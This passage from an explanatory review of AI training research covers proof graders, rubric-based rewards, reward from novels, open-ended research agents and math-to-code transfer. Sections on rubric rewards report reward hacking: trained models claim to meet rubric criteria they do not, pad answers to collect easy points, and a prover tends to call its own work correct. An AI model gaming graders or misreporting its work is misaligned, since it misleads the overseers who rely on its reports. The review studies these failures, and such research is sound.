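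Moshkov and colleagues also measured how much the special training added. They gave each version the same kind of search on 30 development problems worth 210 points, and a jury of models from other companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) marked the results. The original model scored 162, the SFT version 165 and the RL version 180. Training on graded proofs helped, but the general model already had most of the ability once it could search, check and revise.

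A much smaller model can learn from graded proofs too. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of NVIDIA's. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which gave it a head start. For the graded training, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, with points for intermediate results and a list of errors that deserve no credit. A fairly small model then graded each attempt against the scheme for that problem. QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem. Qu and colleagues say the method suits any field with written marking schemes, but their benchmarks are all mathematical.

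### When the grader is wrong

A grader that seems accurate can still reward many bad proofs. Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems it attempts, and its grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts 90 of the 100 correct proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it rewards are wrong.

In general, if a share *p* of attempts is correct, and the grader accepts a share *a* of correct proofs and *b* of wrong ones, the wrong share of accepted proofs is

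(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the problems get harder and the model solves only 1% of them, the same grader accepts 9 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones per 1,000 attempts, so 92% of the rewarded proofs are wrong. The reward is least reliable on problems that the model rarely solves, which are also the ones it could learn most from. Developers can make the reward more reliable by choosing easier problems. Moshkov and colleagues kept only problems that their model solved in one, two or three out of four attempts, and Qu and colleagues removed those that their starting model never solved. Both had other reasons to do this, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward.

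Real graders can be worse than the one in the example. Moshkov and colleagues tested several on 300 proofs, taking the jury's verdict as correct. Each version of the model read every proof eight times. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the graders' error rates.

| Grader and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong share of accepted proofs if 10% of attempts are correct | The same if 50% are correct |
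|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all 8 readings agree | 31.6% | 22.8% | 79% | 29% |
| RL version, all 8 agree | 12.4% | 64.2% | 76% | 26% |
| SFT version, all 8 agree | 4.5% | 69.1% | 57% | 13% |
| RL and SFT versions, all 16 agree | 1.1% | 81.3% | 35% | 6% |
| RL and SFT versions, 12 of 16 agree | 25.4% | 30.9% | 77% | 27% |

The 300 proofs included unusually many difficult ones with high scores, so these rates would probably be better on an ordinary batch. The 1.1% is also uncertain, because it is based on only two wrong proofs. Even so, the strictest rule in the table accepts few bad proofs only because it rejects four out of five good ones. That is tolerable during a search, where a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can return to it. It does more harm in RL, because each wrong rejection makes the model slightly less likely to produce a correct argument.

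Whether such errors ruin the training depends on their pattern. In the first example, the average reward across all attempts is 0.18. Correct proofs receive 0.9 on average, an advantage of +0.72, while wrong proofs receive 0.1, an advantage of −0.08. If the grader's mistakes are random, training still favours correct proofs, even though half of the rewarded proofs are wrong. But suppose the grader always accepts one kind of bad argument, found in a tenth of the wrong proofs, and rejects all the other wrong ones. The average rewards stay the same, but every proof with that argument now has an advantage of +0.82, more than the average for a correct proof, so training will make the bad argument more common.

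Repeated grading removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. If two readings made independent mistakes and both had to accept, the grader in the example would accept 81% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones, and the share of accepted proofs that were wrong would fall from half to a tenth. Moshkov and colleagues found that mistakes are not independent. Their contest panel, which required all 16 readings by the RL and SFT versions to agree, accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of these full marks. Of the other two, one lost a point for a formality. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion, but each of the model's three versions had given it full marks in all eight of its readings.

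Using models from several companies doesn't remove the problem either. At the 2026 Olympiad, NVIDIA's own grading models and the outside jury of models each gave the system about 32 points, two more than the officials awarded. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where both groups gave credit that the human graders did not.

Graders may accept flawed proofs partly because of what happens early in their training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofVerifier* that untrained graders tend to accept proofs, since an acceptance can be short while a rejection has to locate the flaw. A standard form of RL then strengthens the short acceptances more than the long rejections. Yang and colleagues changed how the training weights long and short responses, and their best grader judged 82.4% of 238 human-labelled proofs correctly, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5-mini and 59% for accepting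 every proof.

### What the method takes from mathematics

Several parts of DeepSeek's training method would work in any field where experts can score examples, though other parts rely on features of mathematics. A developer can train a grader on the experts' scores, check the grader's reasons as well as its verdicts, reward the model for assessing its own work honestly, and retrain the grader as the model improves.

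The most important of these is agreement. Experts' scores can replace stored answers only if other experts would have given roughly the same scores. Yang and colleagues relied on agreement to save labour. They had three language models judge each proof a total of five times, kept only the unanimous verdicts, and had people check a sample from each batch. In the batches they kept, the models agreed with the human checkers 94.3% of the time, and the work took under 100 hours instead of at least 1,200. Even in mathematics, they had to discard 12 of 30 batches for failing the checks. If experienced scientists often disagree about research plans, one scientist's score is not a good target for a grader.

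A critic can also point to the line where a proof fails, and someone else can check that line without working through the whole proof. This makes confirming a fault easier than finding it, which the meta-verifier depends on. But the main fault of a research plan may be that the result won't matter to anyone, and a critic can't trace that to a particular line.

One serious error invalidates a proof, so it makes sense for DeepSeek to require that a proof pass all 64 checks. The same rule would reject good reports and designs along with bad ones, because at least one reader in 64 would nearly always object to something. A grader for such work has to weigh faults against merits, which is harder to train.

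Mathematics also has a large supply of problems. DeepSeek found thousands on one website, and its model could attempt each many times in a day. In many other fields, a developer would have to write the tasks and might wait months to learn whether a plan succeeded.

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof written in Lean, but a model may still have to judge part of the result. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons in ordinary language and then produces a Lean proof. For the 2026 Olympiad, the system's developers added a model as a final judge, because a valid Lean proof might still leave out part of the problem or of the original argument.

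### Rewards from written rubrics

In other fields, the usual substitute for a proof grader is a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A model decides which criteria each response meets, and a program adds up the points. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each. They had OpenAI models write the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using RL with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

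One of their examples concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives a bicarbonate dose of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. In the version of the method that adds up points, the rubric has two essential criteria worth 1.0 each (using the formula and recommending the lower dose), three important ones worth 0.7 each, an optional one worth 0.3 and one about a pitfall worth 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that recommended all 780 units would presumably lose the points for the lower dose (1.0), the reason for it (0.7) and the pitfall (0.9). If it met every other criterion, it would still earn 2.7 points, or 51% of the maximum, despite advising about five times the recommended dose.

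In the version that performed best, the grader skips this arithmetic, reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a grader's mark without a rubric, this version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In a separate test on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations, the model scored 23.9% after training without a rubric and 35.9% after training with one. Training by comparing each response with a reference answer gave 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, about two-thirds of the gain from rubrics written with them.

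GPT-4o-mini graded the model's responses both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation. The evaluation used different criteria, but training could still have taught the model to write in a way that GPT-4o-mini scores generously. GPQA is a more independent check because it has an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller. However, GPQA can't measure the quality of open-ended advice.

A later study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), describes similar training on the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but with different graders for training and evaluation. The evaluation grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored medical answers on two sets of criteria. On HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency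 referral, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the reply ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Cutting answers by 42% did not restore the score, so length was not the cause. The researchers blame the scoring method, which adds up points and so lets a response make up for a missing decision by meeting easy criteria. They checked this before any training by editing the original model's answers and scoring them again. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

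When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave points for a group only if a response met every criterion in it, the second score recovered to 36.8 and the first rose to 35.0. The better formula solved only part of the problem, because the model still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than it had before training.

Results differed for other kinds of work. The researchers had two models from different companies judge pairs of answers from the trained and untrained models, without a rubric. Both judges favored the untrained model's answers to medical questions, but almost always chose the trained model's answers on writing tasks. For science questions, one judge chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so whether the training looks successful on such questions can depend on the choice of judge. The writing result is the most encouraging, but RL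 may account for little of the improvement. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 after RL with rubrics, and to 63.9 after only imitating example responses.

RL did better than imitation on GPQA, which is scored against an answer key. After RL on science questions with rubrics, the larger model's score rose from 42.9 to 49.8, while imitation lowered it to 31.0. Rubric rewards can evidently produce gains that don't depend on a grader's judgment. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), also covers work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone. Developers who already train on mathematics and code could therefore add rubric rewards and keep their existing ones.

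Models can also learn to raise their grades by claiming that their work is good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that responses increasingly claimed to meet the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation it required, and that the grader could still give them high marks. DeepSeek's prover also tended to call its own work correct, and its developers added a reward for accurate self-assessment to prevent this. After 600 training steps in the rubric experiment, all eight responses to a question got full marks in 41% of cases, and in those cases the scores could no longer be used to separate better responses from worse ones.

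*CARE* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in the criteria from bad behaviour that no criterion covers, and recommends updating the rubrics during training as new tricks appear. DeepSeek updated its grader for much the same reason, but had the advantage of a meta-verifier that could confirm each newly reported fault. In medicine, someone first has to notice that answers are getting worse even as their scores rise.

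### Training on novels without a grader

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model on fiction without using a model to judge whether a story is good. They used 30 books published in 2024 or later, 22 of them for training. For each chapter, the model receives a summary of the story so far, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what comes next. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan. The researchers then measure how much the plan helps a second copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, to predict the actual chapter.

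The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a text better. If the author's chapter has a perplexity of 10.0 without the plan and 9.8 with it, the improvement is 2%. An improvement of 2% or more earns the full reward of 1, one between 1% and 2% earns 0.9, and a smaller one earns 0.5 or nothing. A program can calculate the reward, so it is verifiable even though the quality of fiction is not. The method assumes that a plan which makes a good author's chapter more predictable will also help a model write a better chapter.

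To test that assumption, Gurung and Lapata recruited people who worked in creative writing to compare pairs of chapters. These readers had no part in the training reward, so this evaluation is more independent than any of the rubric studies. The estimated probability that they preferred a chapter written from the trained model's plan was 76.5% against a chapter written without a plan, and 64.7% against one written from an untrained model's plan. The second comparison is the fairer measure of what the training added. A model trained to imitate the chapters directly did badly, partly because it repeated itself.

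Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements. If readers had no preference, a result of at least 13 to 7 for the trained model would occur about 13% of the time, so the advantage over untrained planning is uncertain. The effect was also smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters than in the main one with 7 billion. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the human author's chapter to any model's.

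The experiment shows that a developer can sometimes avoid the problem of grading by using good human work as the target. Flattery might raise a grader's score, but it can't raise this reward, because the author's text is fixed. The method needs many good examples, though, and it rewards a plan only for leading towards what the author wrote, so an excellent plan for a different chapter would get little reward.

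### Open-ended work and the "growing chasm"

Except for the ones on proofs, these experiments used small models, and they don't show how well the best systems now do on open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

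In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

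The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. An accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also used AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews included many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. In these cases, the agents often had usable criticism and failed to act on it, so a better grader alone would not have fixed the papers. Training that rewards an agent for acting on such criticism, as a prover learns to do when it revises a proof, might help more.

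The essay acknowledges the experiment's limits. The experiment covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. The organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, though they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them. A reader commented that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may have come from the software that ran the agents, not from the models. More fundamentally, the experiment measured performance only once, so it is good evidence of a gap in these two cases but can't show that the gap is growing.

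Another essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark suggests. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. This supports the idea of a widening gap between benchmarks and practice. But real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, such as unclear instructions and missing background, so difficulty of verification may explain only part of the gap.

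Some results count against the view that agents generally fail at long real-world tasks. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduced Kapoor and Narayanan's project for testing agents on long, realistic tasks. In the project's first test, according to a summary on daily.dev, an agent built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store almost unaided, for about $1,000 and with only two errors. The task was long and messy, but success was easy to verify because the app either appears in the store or does not. The result is therefore little evidence of how agents perform on work that only an expert can judge.

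Proofs are the best evidence against a general gap between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. The best public models rose from 13 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems to full marks, confirmed by human experts, on the 2026 problems. Differences between the two sets of problems can't account for such a large rise. No program could check these proofs, yet models improved at writing them about as fast as they have at anything. If the gap is also growing in AI research, the lack of an automatic check is not enough to explain it. A proof answers a complete question and is judged by a shared standard, and a reader can point to any faults in it. The two research projects offered much less of all three.

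## Experiments on whether training in mathematics improves coding and other skills

Researchers have studied whether mathematical training improves programming by training open-weight models on mathematics alone and then testing them on code. In most of these experiments, reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics has improved performance on short programming problems, although the effect depends on the model and has sometimes been negative. Gains on tasks in real repositories have been much harder to achieve, and adding mathematics to a coding agent's training in the wrong way can make the agent worse.

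### The same problems, learned by RL and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. In the RL version, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for a correct final answer. In the two SFT versions, it imitated correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One set included the larger model's long reasoning, and the other was generated with that reasoning turned off.

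| Benchmark | Before training | RL | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
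| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

LiveCodeBench consists of short programming problems graded by automated tests. RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 without any programming in the training data, while both SFT versions did worse than the untrained model. The SFT version with long reasoning nearly matched the RL version on three of the four mathematics benchmarks but still lost almost eight points in programming, so getting better at mathematics was evidently not enough to improve the model's code. The SFT versions also became much worse at following instructions, falling from 69.2 to about 42 on the IFEval benchmark, where the RL version scored 70.0.

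To find the reason, Huan and colleagues counted the tokens in each model's answer that the original model would have ranked differently. For a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, there were 15 in the RL model's answer and 390 in the SFT model's. For a resignation email, there were 14 and 158, and the SFT model's included many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in mathematical reasoning but not in an email. RL trains the model on its own attempts, so it mostly adjusts how often the model does things it could already do. SFT trains the model to imitate another model's writing, which changes how it writes on every kind of task.

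SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL did. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so some of the damage may have come from larger updates rather than from imitation itself.

### Recalculating the Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark in a group, they divide the change in score by the score before training, and then they average these relative gains over the group. The index for other kinds of reasoning is

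TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other reasoning) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

A value of 100% would mean that the other benchmarks improved as much, in relative terms, as mathematics did. The RL model's four relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its gains on the other four benchmarks are 37% on LiveCodeBench, 35% on GPQA-Diamond, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, an average of 148%. Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of 84%, which looks like very strong transfer.

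Nearly all of the gain comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The researchers used only its multiple-choice questions, on which guessing among four options would score 25. The untrained model scored below that, probably because it failed to give many answers in the form that the marking program expected. All three kinds of training fixed this, and the two SFT versions gained more than the RL version. The next table shows the index with and without ACPBench.

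| Model | Index in the paper | Index from the published scores | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 79.6% | 83.9% | 15.0% |
| SFT, long reasoning | 68.6% | 85.7% | −0.5% |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 741.5% | 741.5% | −24.9% |

The match in the last row suggests that the researchers used this formula and that the other two printed values are errors. The 68.6% equals the same model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. The paper also gives the RL model's average on the four non-mathematical benchmarks as 60.0, but those four scores average 51.0.

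The 741.5% shows a second weakness of the index. This SFT model improved so little in mathematics that dividing by its gain gives a huge number, so it had the highest index of the three even though it got worse at programming. Leaving out ACPBench makes the transfer much smaller but strengthens the paper's main conclusion, because only the RL model still has a positive index.

Percentage points describe the effect on coding better than the index does. The RL model gained about 26 points on average in mathematics and 10.9 in programming. The programming gain is substantial for training that contained no code, but much smaller than the index suggests.

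### Other models and other mixtures

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had already found a similar benefit in models that could reason before the RL began. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics alone raised both the mathematics and LiveCodeBench scores of two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. RL on code then raised the coding scores further with almost no loss in mathematics, and the final coding scores were higher than those from code training without the mathematics stage. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports the same effect with stronger starting models, so the benefit didn't depend on starting with a weak model.

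One explanation is that many programming problems are essentially mathematical. The first AceReason paper attributed much of the gain to coding problems about algebra, counting and combinatorics. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) disputes this. It reports that RL on mathematics improved coding, that RL on code improved AIME scores, and that a comparison of individual problems did not fit the earlier explanation. Among other improvements, it reports that trained models were better at combining and summarising their earlier steps. If this helps explain the gains, the benefit should reach many tasks that require a long chain of reasoning, including some with no mathematics.

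*Can One Domain Help Others?*, a 2025 study, found the opposite result for coding. RL on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles but often reduced it on code. The choice of coding benchmarks may explain some of the disagreement. This study used HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short functions that need little planning, whereas LiveCodeBench uses programming contest problems, where long reasoning helps more. The study also found that RL on code improved most other skills in a model already trained to follow instructions, but reduced most of them in a base model.

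Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the role of the starting model more directly. They trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled. RL improved mathematics in both models, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions despite the identical training data. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not produce gains on every task. SFT harmed Gemma on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The example solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so learning to imitate them required a bigger change in Gemma.

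### Changing which strategy a model tries

To explain these differences, Cheng and colleagues examined how the Qwen model solved 240 problems before and after RL, with 16 responses to each. Another model sorted the responses by strategy, counting exhaustive search and deriving a formula, for example, as different strategies. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and fell most on coding benchmarks. One programming problem asked for the smallest difference between array elements that are at least a given distance apart. The original model tried three approaches, while the trained model used binary search in all 16 responses.

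Their mathematical account treats each response as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Under simplifying assumptions, RL keeps the strategies that the training problems reward and discards the others. The chance that the trained model chooses a strategy that works on a new problem is then

(original probability of strategies that are both kept and valid) / (original probability of all the strategies kept).

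Suppose that on a coding task the original model derives a formula 50% of the time, searches exhaustively 30% of the time and simulates the process 20% of the time, and that only searching and simulating work. The model then has a 50% chance of choosing a method that works. If training in mathematics leaves only formulas and searching, that chance falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If it leaves only searching, the chance rises to 100%, and if it leaves only formulas, the chance falls to zero. The same training can therefore help on one task and hurt on another, or improve one model and worsen another that started with a different mix of methods.

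However, about 13% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same problem. The original model might have used some of these strategies if given more attempts.

This narrowing matters for systems that make many attempts and select one. Cheng and colleagues also measured how many problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL most often raised the single-attempt score but lowered the score over 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

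### A learned update smaller than a kilobyte

The most favourable result for mathematics comes from a study of statistical guarantees. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They compressed what each model had learned into 3,984 numbers, each with one of five possible values. The update for mathematics took up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. An update that small can't store the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems, so if it works on those problems, it will probably work on new ones of the same kind. The team used this reasoning to calculate a minimum accuracy on new problems that holds with 95% confidence.

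Testing an update in a different domain needs a simpler guarantee. The researchers measure accuracy on *m* problems from the new domain, with *n* answers to each, and subtract a margin of

(1 + √(1/*n*)) × √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*m*)),

where *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With their 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a *δ* of 0.05, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points.

Even after this subtraction, the mathematics update scored higher than the original model in all three other domains, and no other domain's update transferred as well. The largest gain was 25.9 points, on general knowledge. Training on database queries left the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the original model's score.

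The 25.9-point gain probably overstates how much reasoning transferred. In both mathematics and general knowledge, the marking program accepted answers only if the model put them in a particular kind of box. Training on mathematics would have taught the model to do this even if it did not improve the model's reasoning. The improvement in programming is better evidence of transfer, because the model's code was run against tests.

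The small size of the update also supports the idea that RL mainly redirects existing abilities. A few thousand bits can hold a preference for working carefully through a problem, which a model can apply to what it already knows about code, but they can't hold much new knowledge about programming.

Mathematics was also the better training source in an experiment on judging answers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes using RL to train small models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Practice on mathematics made them better at selecting programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. The researchers suggest that the training signal from programs is noisier, because tests sometimes accept a faulty program or reject a good one, and that comparing programs requires attention to more things at once, such as unusual inputs and running time.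 The result is relevant to whether better judgement of proofs might carry over to software, although these models learned from answers that a program had already marked.

### Adding mathematical reasoning to a coding agent

Unlike these experiments, *M2A* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work in a repository, using SWE-bench Verified. The models were built on Qwen3-8B-Base. The basic agent was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 recorded coding sessions. A second model was trained on the same number of sessions plus 30,000 examples of mathematical reasoning.

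Adding mathematics to the training data lowered the share of tasks the agent solved from 44.0% to 41.1%. The agent wrote longer reasoning at each step but took fewer steps. Both models trained on the same number of coding examples, so less coding practice can't explain the drop. Training for fewer or more passes through the data didn't help, and the agent still solved between 39.2% and 41.1% of tasks.

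The team then tried combining finished models without further training. When two models are built from the same base, each differs from it by a set of changes to the weights. Model merging adds one model's changes to the other model, in the hope that the result has both sets of skills. The team added the changes from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to the coding agent. The table shows averages over three runs for the two agents, the reasoning model alone and several of the merges.

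| Model | Tasks solved | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on coding sessions | 44.0% | 253 | 175 |
| Agent trained on coding and mathematics | 41.1% | 347 | 150 |
| Reasoning model alone | 0.2% | 1,801 | 9 |
| Simple addition of the changes | 47.6% | 837 | 87 |
| DARE, which drops some changes at random | 22.0% | 1,219 | 69 |
| RAIN-Merging, which protects the format of the reasoning | 43.2% | 263 | 170 |
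| M2A | 51.2% | 327 | 178 |

The reasoning model alone solved almost nothing because it thought at length and hardly acted. Merging passed some of this habit on to the agent. Simple addition raised the agent's score by 3.6 points but halved the number of steps it took, and DARE ruined the agent. Simple addition helped only within a narrow range of strengths. Slightly above that range, the agent reasoned until it reached its response limit and stopped interacting with the repository.

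M2A protects the way an agent switches between thinking and acting. The researchers recorded the agent's internal activity around the points where it began or finished reasoning or called a tool. At each layer, this activity is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in a many-dimensional space. The method removes every part of the reasoning model's changes that would respond to these directions, then adds the rest to the agent.

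If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions, and Δ*W* is the reasoning model's change to a layer's weights, the method uses

Δ*W*′ = Δ*W*(*I* − *QQ*ᵀ)

and

*W*(merged) = *W*(agent) + *α*Δ*W*′,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and *α* sets the strength of the merge. Multiplying an input by *QQ*ᵀ keeps only the part that lies along the protected directions, so *I* − *QQ*ᵀ keeps everything else.

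For example, a layer might take two numbers as input, the first of which matters for switching between thinking and acting. If the reasoning model's change adds 3 times the first number and 2 times the second to the layer's output, simple addition would change the output by 5 for the input (1, 1). The projection reduces the factor of 3 to zero, so the output changes by only 2. For the input (1, 0), which lies entirely along the protected direction, the output does not change, and the agent behaves at that moment exactly as before.

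The full method also adjusts *α* for each layer and leaves out layers where the two sets of changes point in less similar directions than average. The projection matters most, since M2A kept only a small part of its gain without it.

M2A's agent reasoned about 30% more per step than the original and took slightly more steps. It averaged 25.3 searches before its first edit, up from 19.5, and then made fewer edits. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because simple addition used more reasoning tokens per task than M2A but solved fewer tasks. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 73,000 tokens for simple addition and 58,000 for M2A. The extra reasoning was more useful when the agent kept gathering evidence between thoughts.

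Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each merge by trying several values on SWE-bench Verified itself, so the 7.2-point gain is somewhat optimistic. They also found gains of 3.8 and 3.2 points with two other programs for running the agent, and 5.4 points with an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. A larger limitation is that the reasoning model they merged was a general one, not trained on mathematics alone. The experiment is good evidence that single-response reasoning can help an agent in a repository, but it doesn't establish how much of that reasoning came from mathematics.

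### Training one domain after another

Large developers can avoid some of these conflicts by also training an agent on repository work. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron-Cascade models with RL on one domain at a time. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the later stages rarely reduced performance in earlier domains and sometimes improved it. This suggests that serious interference between mathematics and code is avoidable, although a lack of harm is weaker evidence of transfer than a benefit would be.

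The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows a sharper contrast between results on contests and on repositories. Its model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO problems. A former IMO gold medallist marked all its solutions except the one to problem 2, which a model graded because the long algebra was hard for a person to check. The next table compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is similar in size, and with Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same base model.

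| Benchmark | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO AnswerBench (mathematics) | 70.4 | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repositories) | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 8.5 | 21.1 | 40.5 |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat the similar-sized Qwen model in mathematics and on short programs, but trailed it by about 19 points on both kinds of agentic work. It achieved gold-medal results in mathematics and two programming contests without matching Qwen in agentic coding. The team attributes the gap to too little knowledge from pre-training and too little RL on agentic tasks.

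The comparison with Nemotron-3-Nano is less useful for measuring transfer. Repository and terminal scores rose by more than 11 points, but the training included software-engineering sessions and RL on repositories, so mathematics may have contributed little or nothing. The team also added a stage in which the model learned from the best earlier version of itself in each domain, partly to recover skills that had declined during training. This decline suggests that training in one domain did not reliably help the others.

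### Why puzzles and repositories give different answers

LiveCodeBench problems, like mathematics problems, are fully described and require a single response. RL strengthens habits that are useful for both, such as checking each step, which may be why RL on mathematics tends to help with LiveCodeBench.

Reasoning is only one part of working in a repository. Suppose an agent finds the right code 60% of the time, then designs a sound repair 70% of the time, and carries it out and tests it properly 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is about 34% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If practice in mathematics raises the second figure by 15 points, to 85%, the success rate rises by only 7 points, to 41%. If the same practice also makes the agent act less, so that it carries out and tests only 60% of its repairs properly, the success rate falls to 31%, lower than before the practice.

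The M2A results are consistent with this explanation, because the merge that preserved the agent's actions did best. It also explains how Huan and colleagues' RL result and Wang and colleagues' disappointing SFT result can both be right. But the two experiments differed in both the training method and the kind of coding they tested. An experiment that applied RL on mathematics to a capable coding agent and then measured its repository work would separate the effects of these two differences.

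### Transfer from other kinds of agent work

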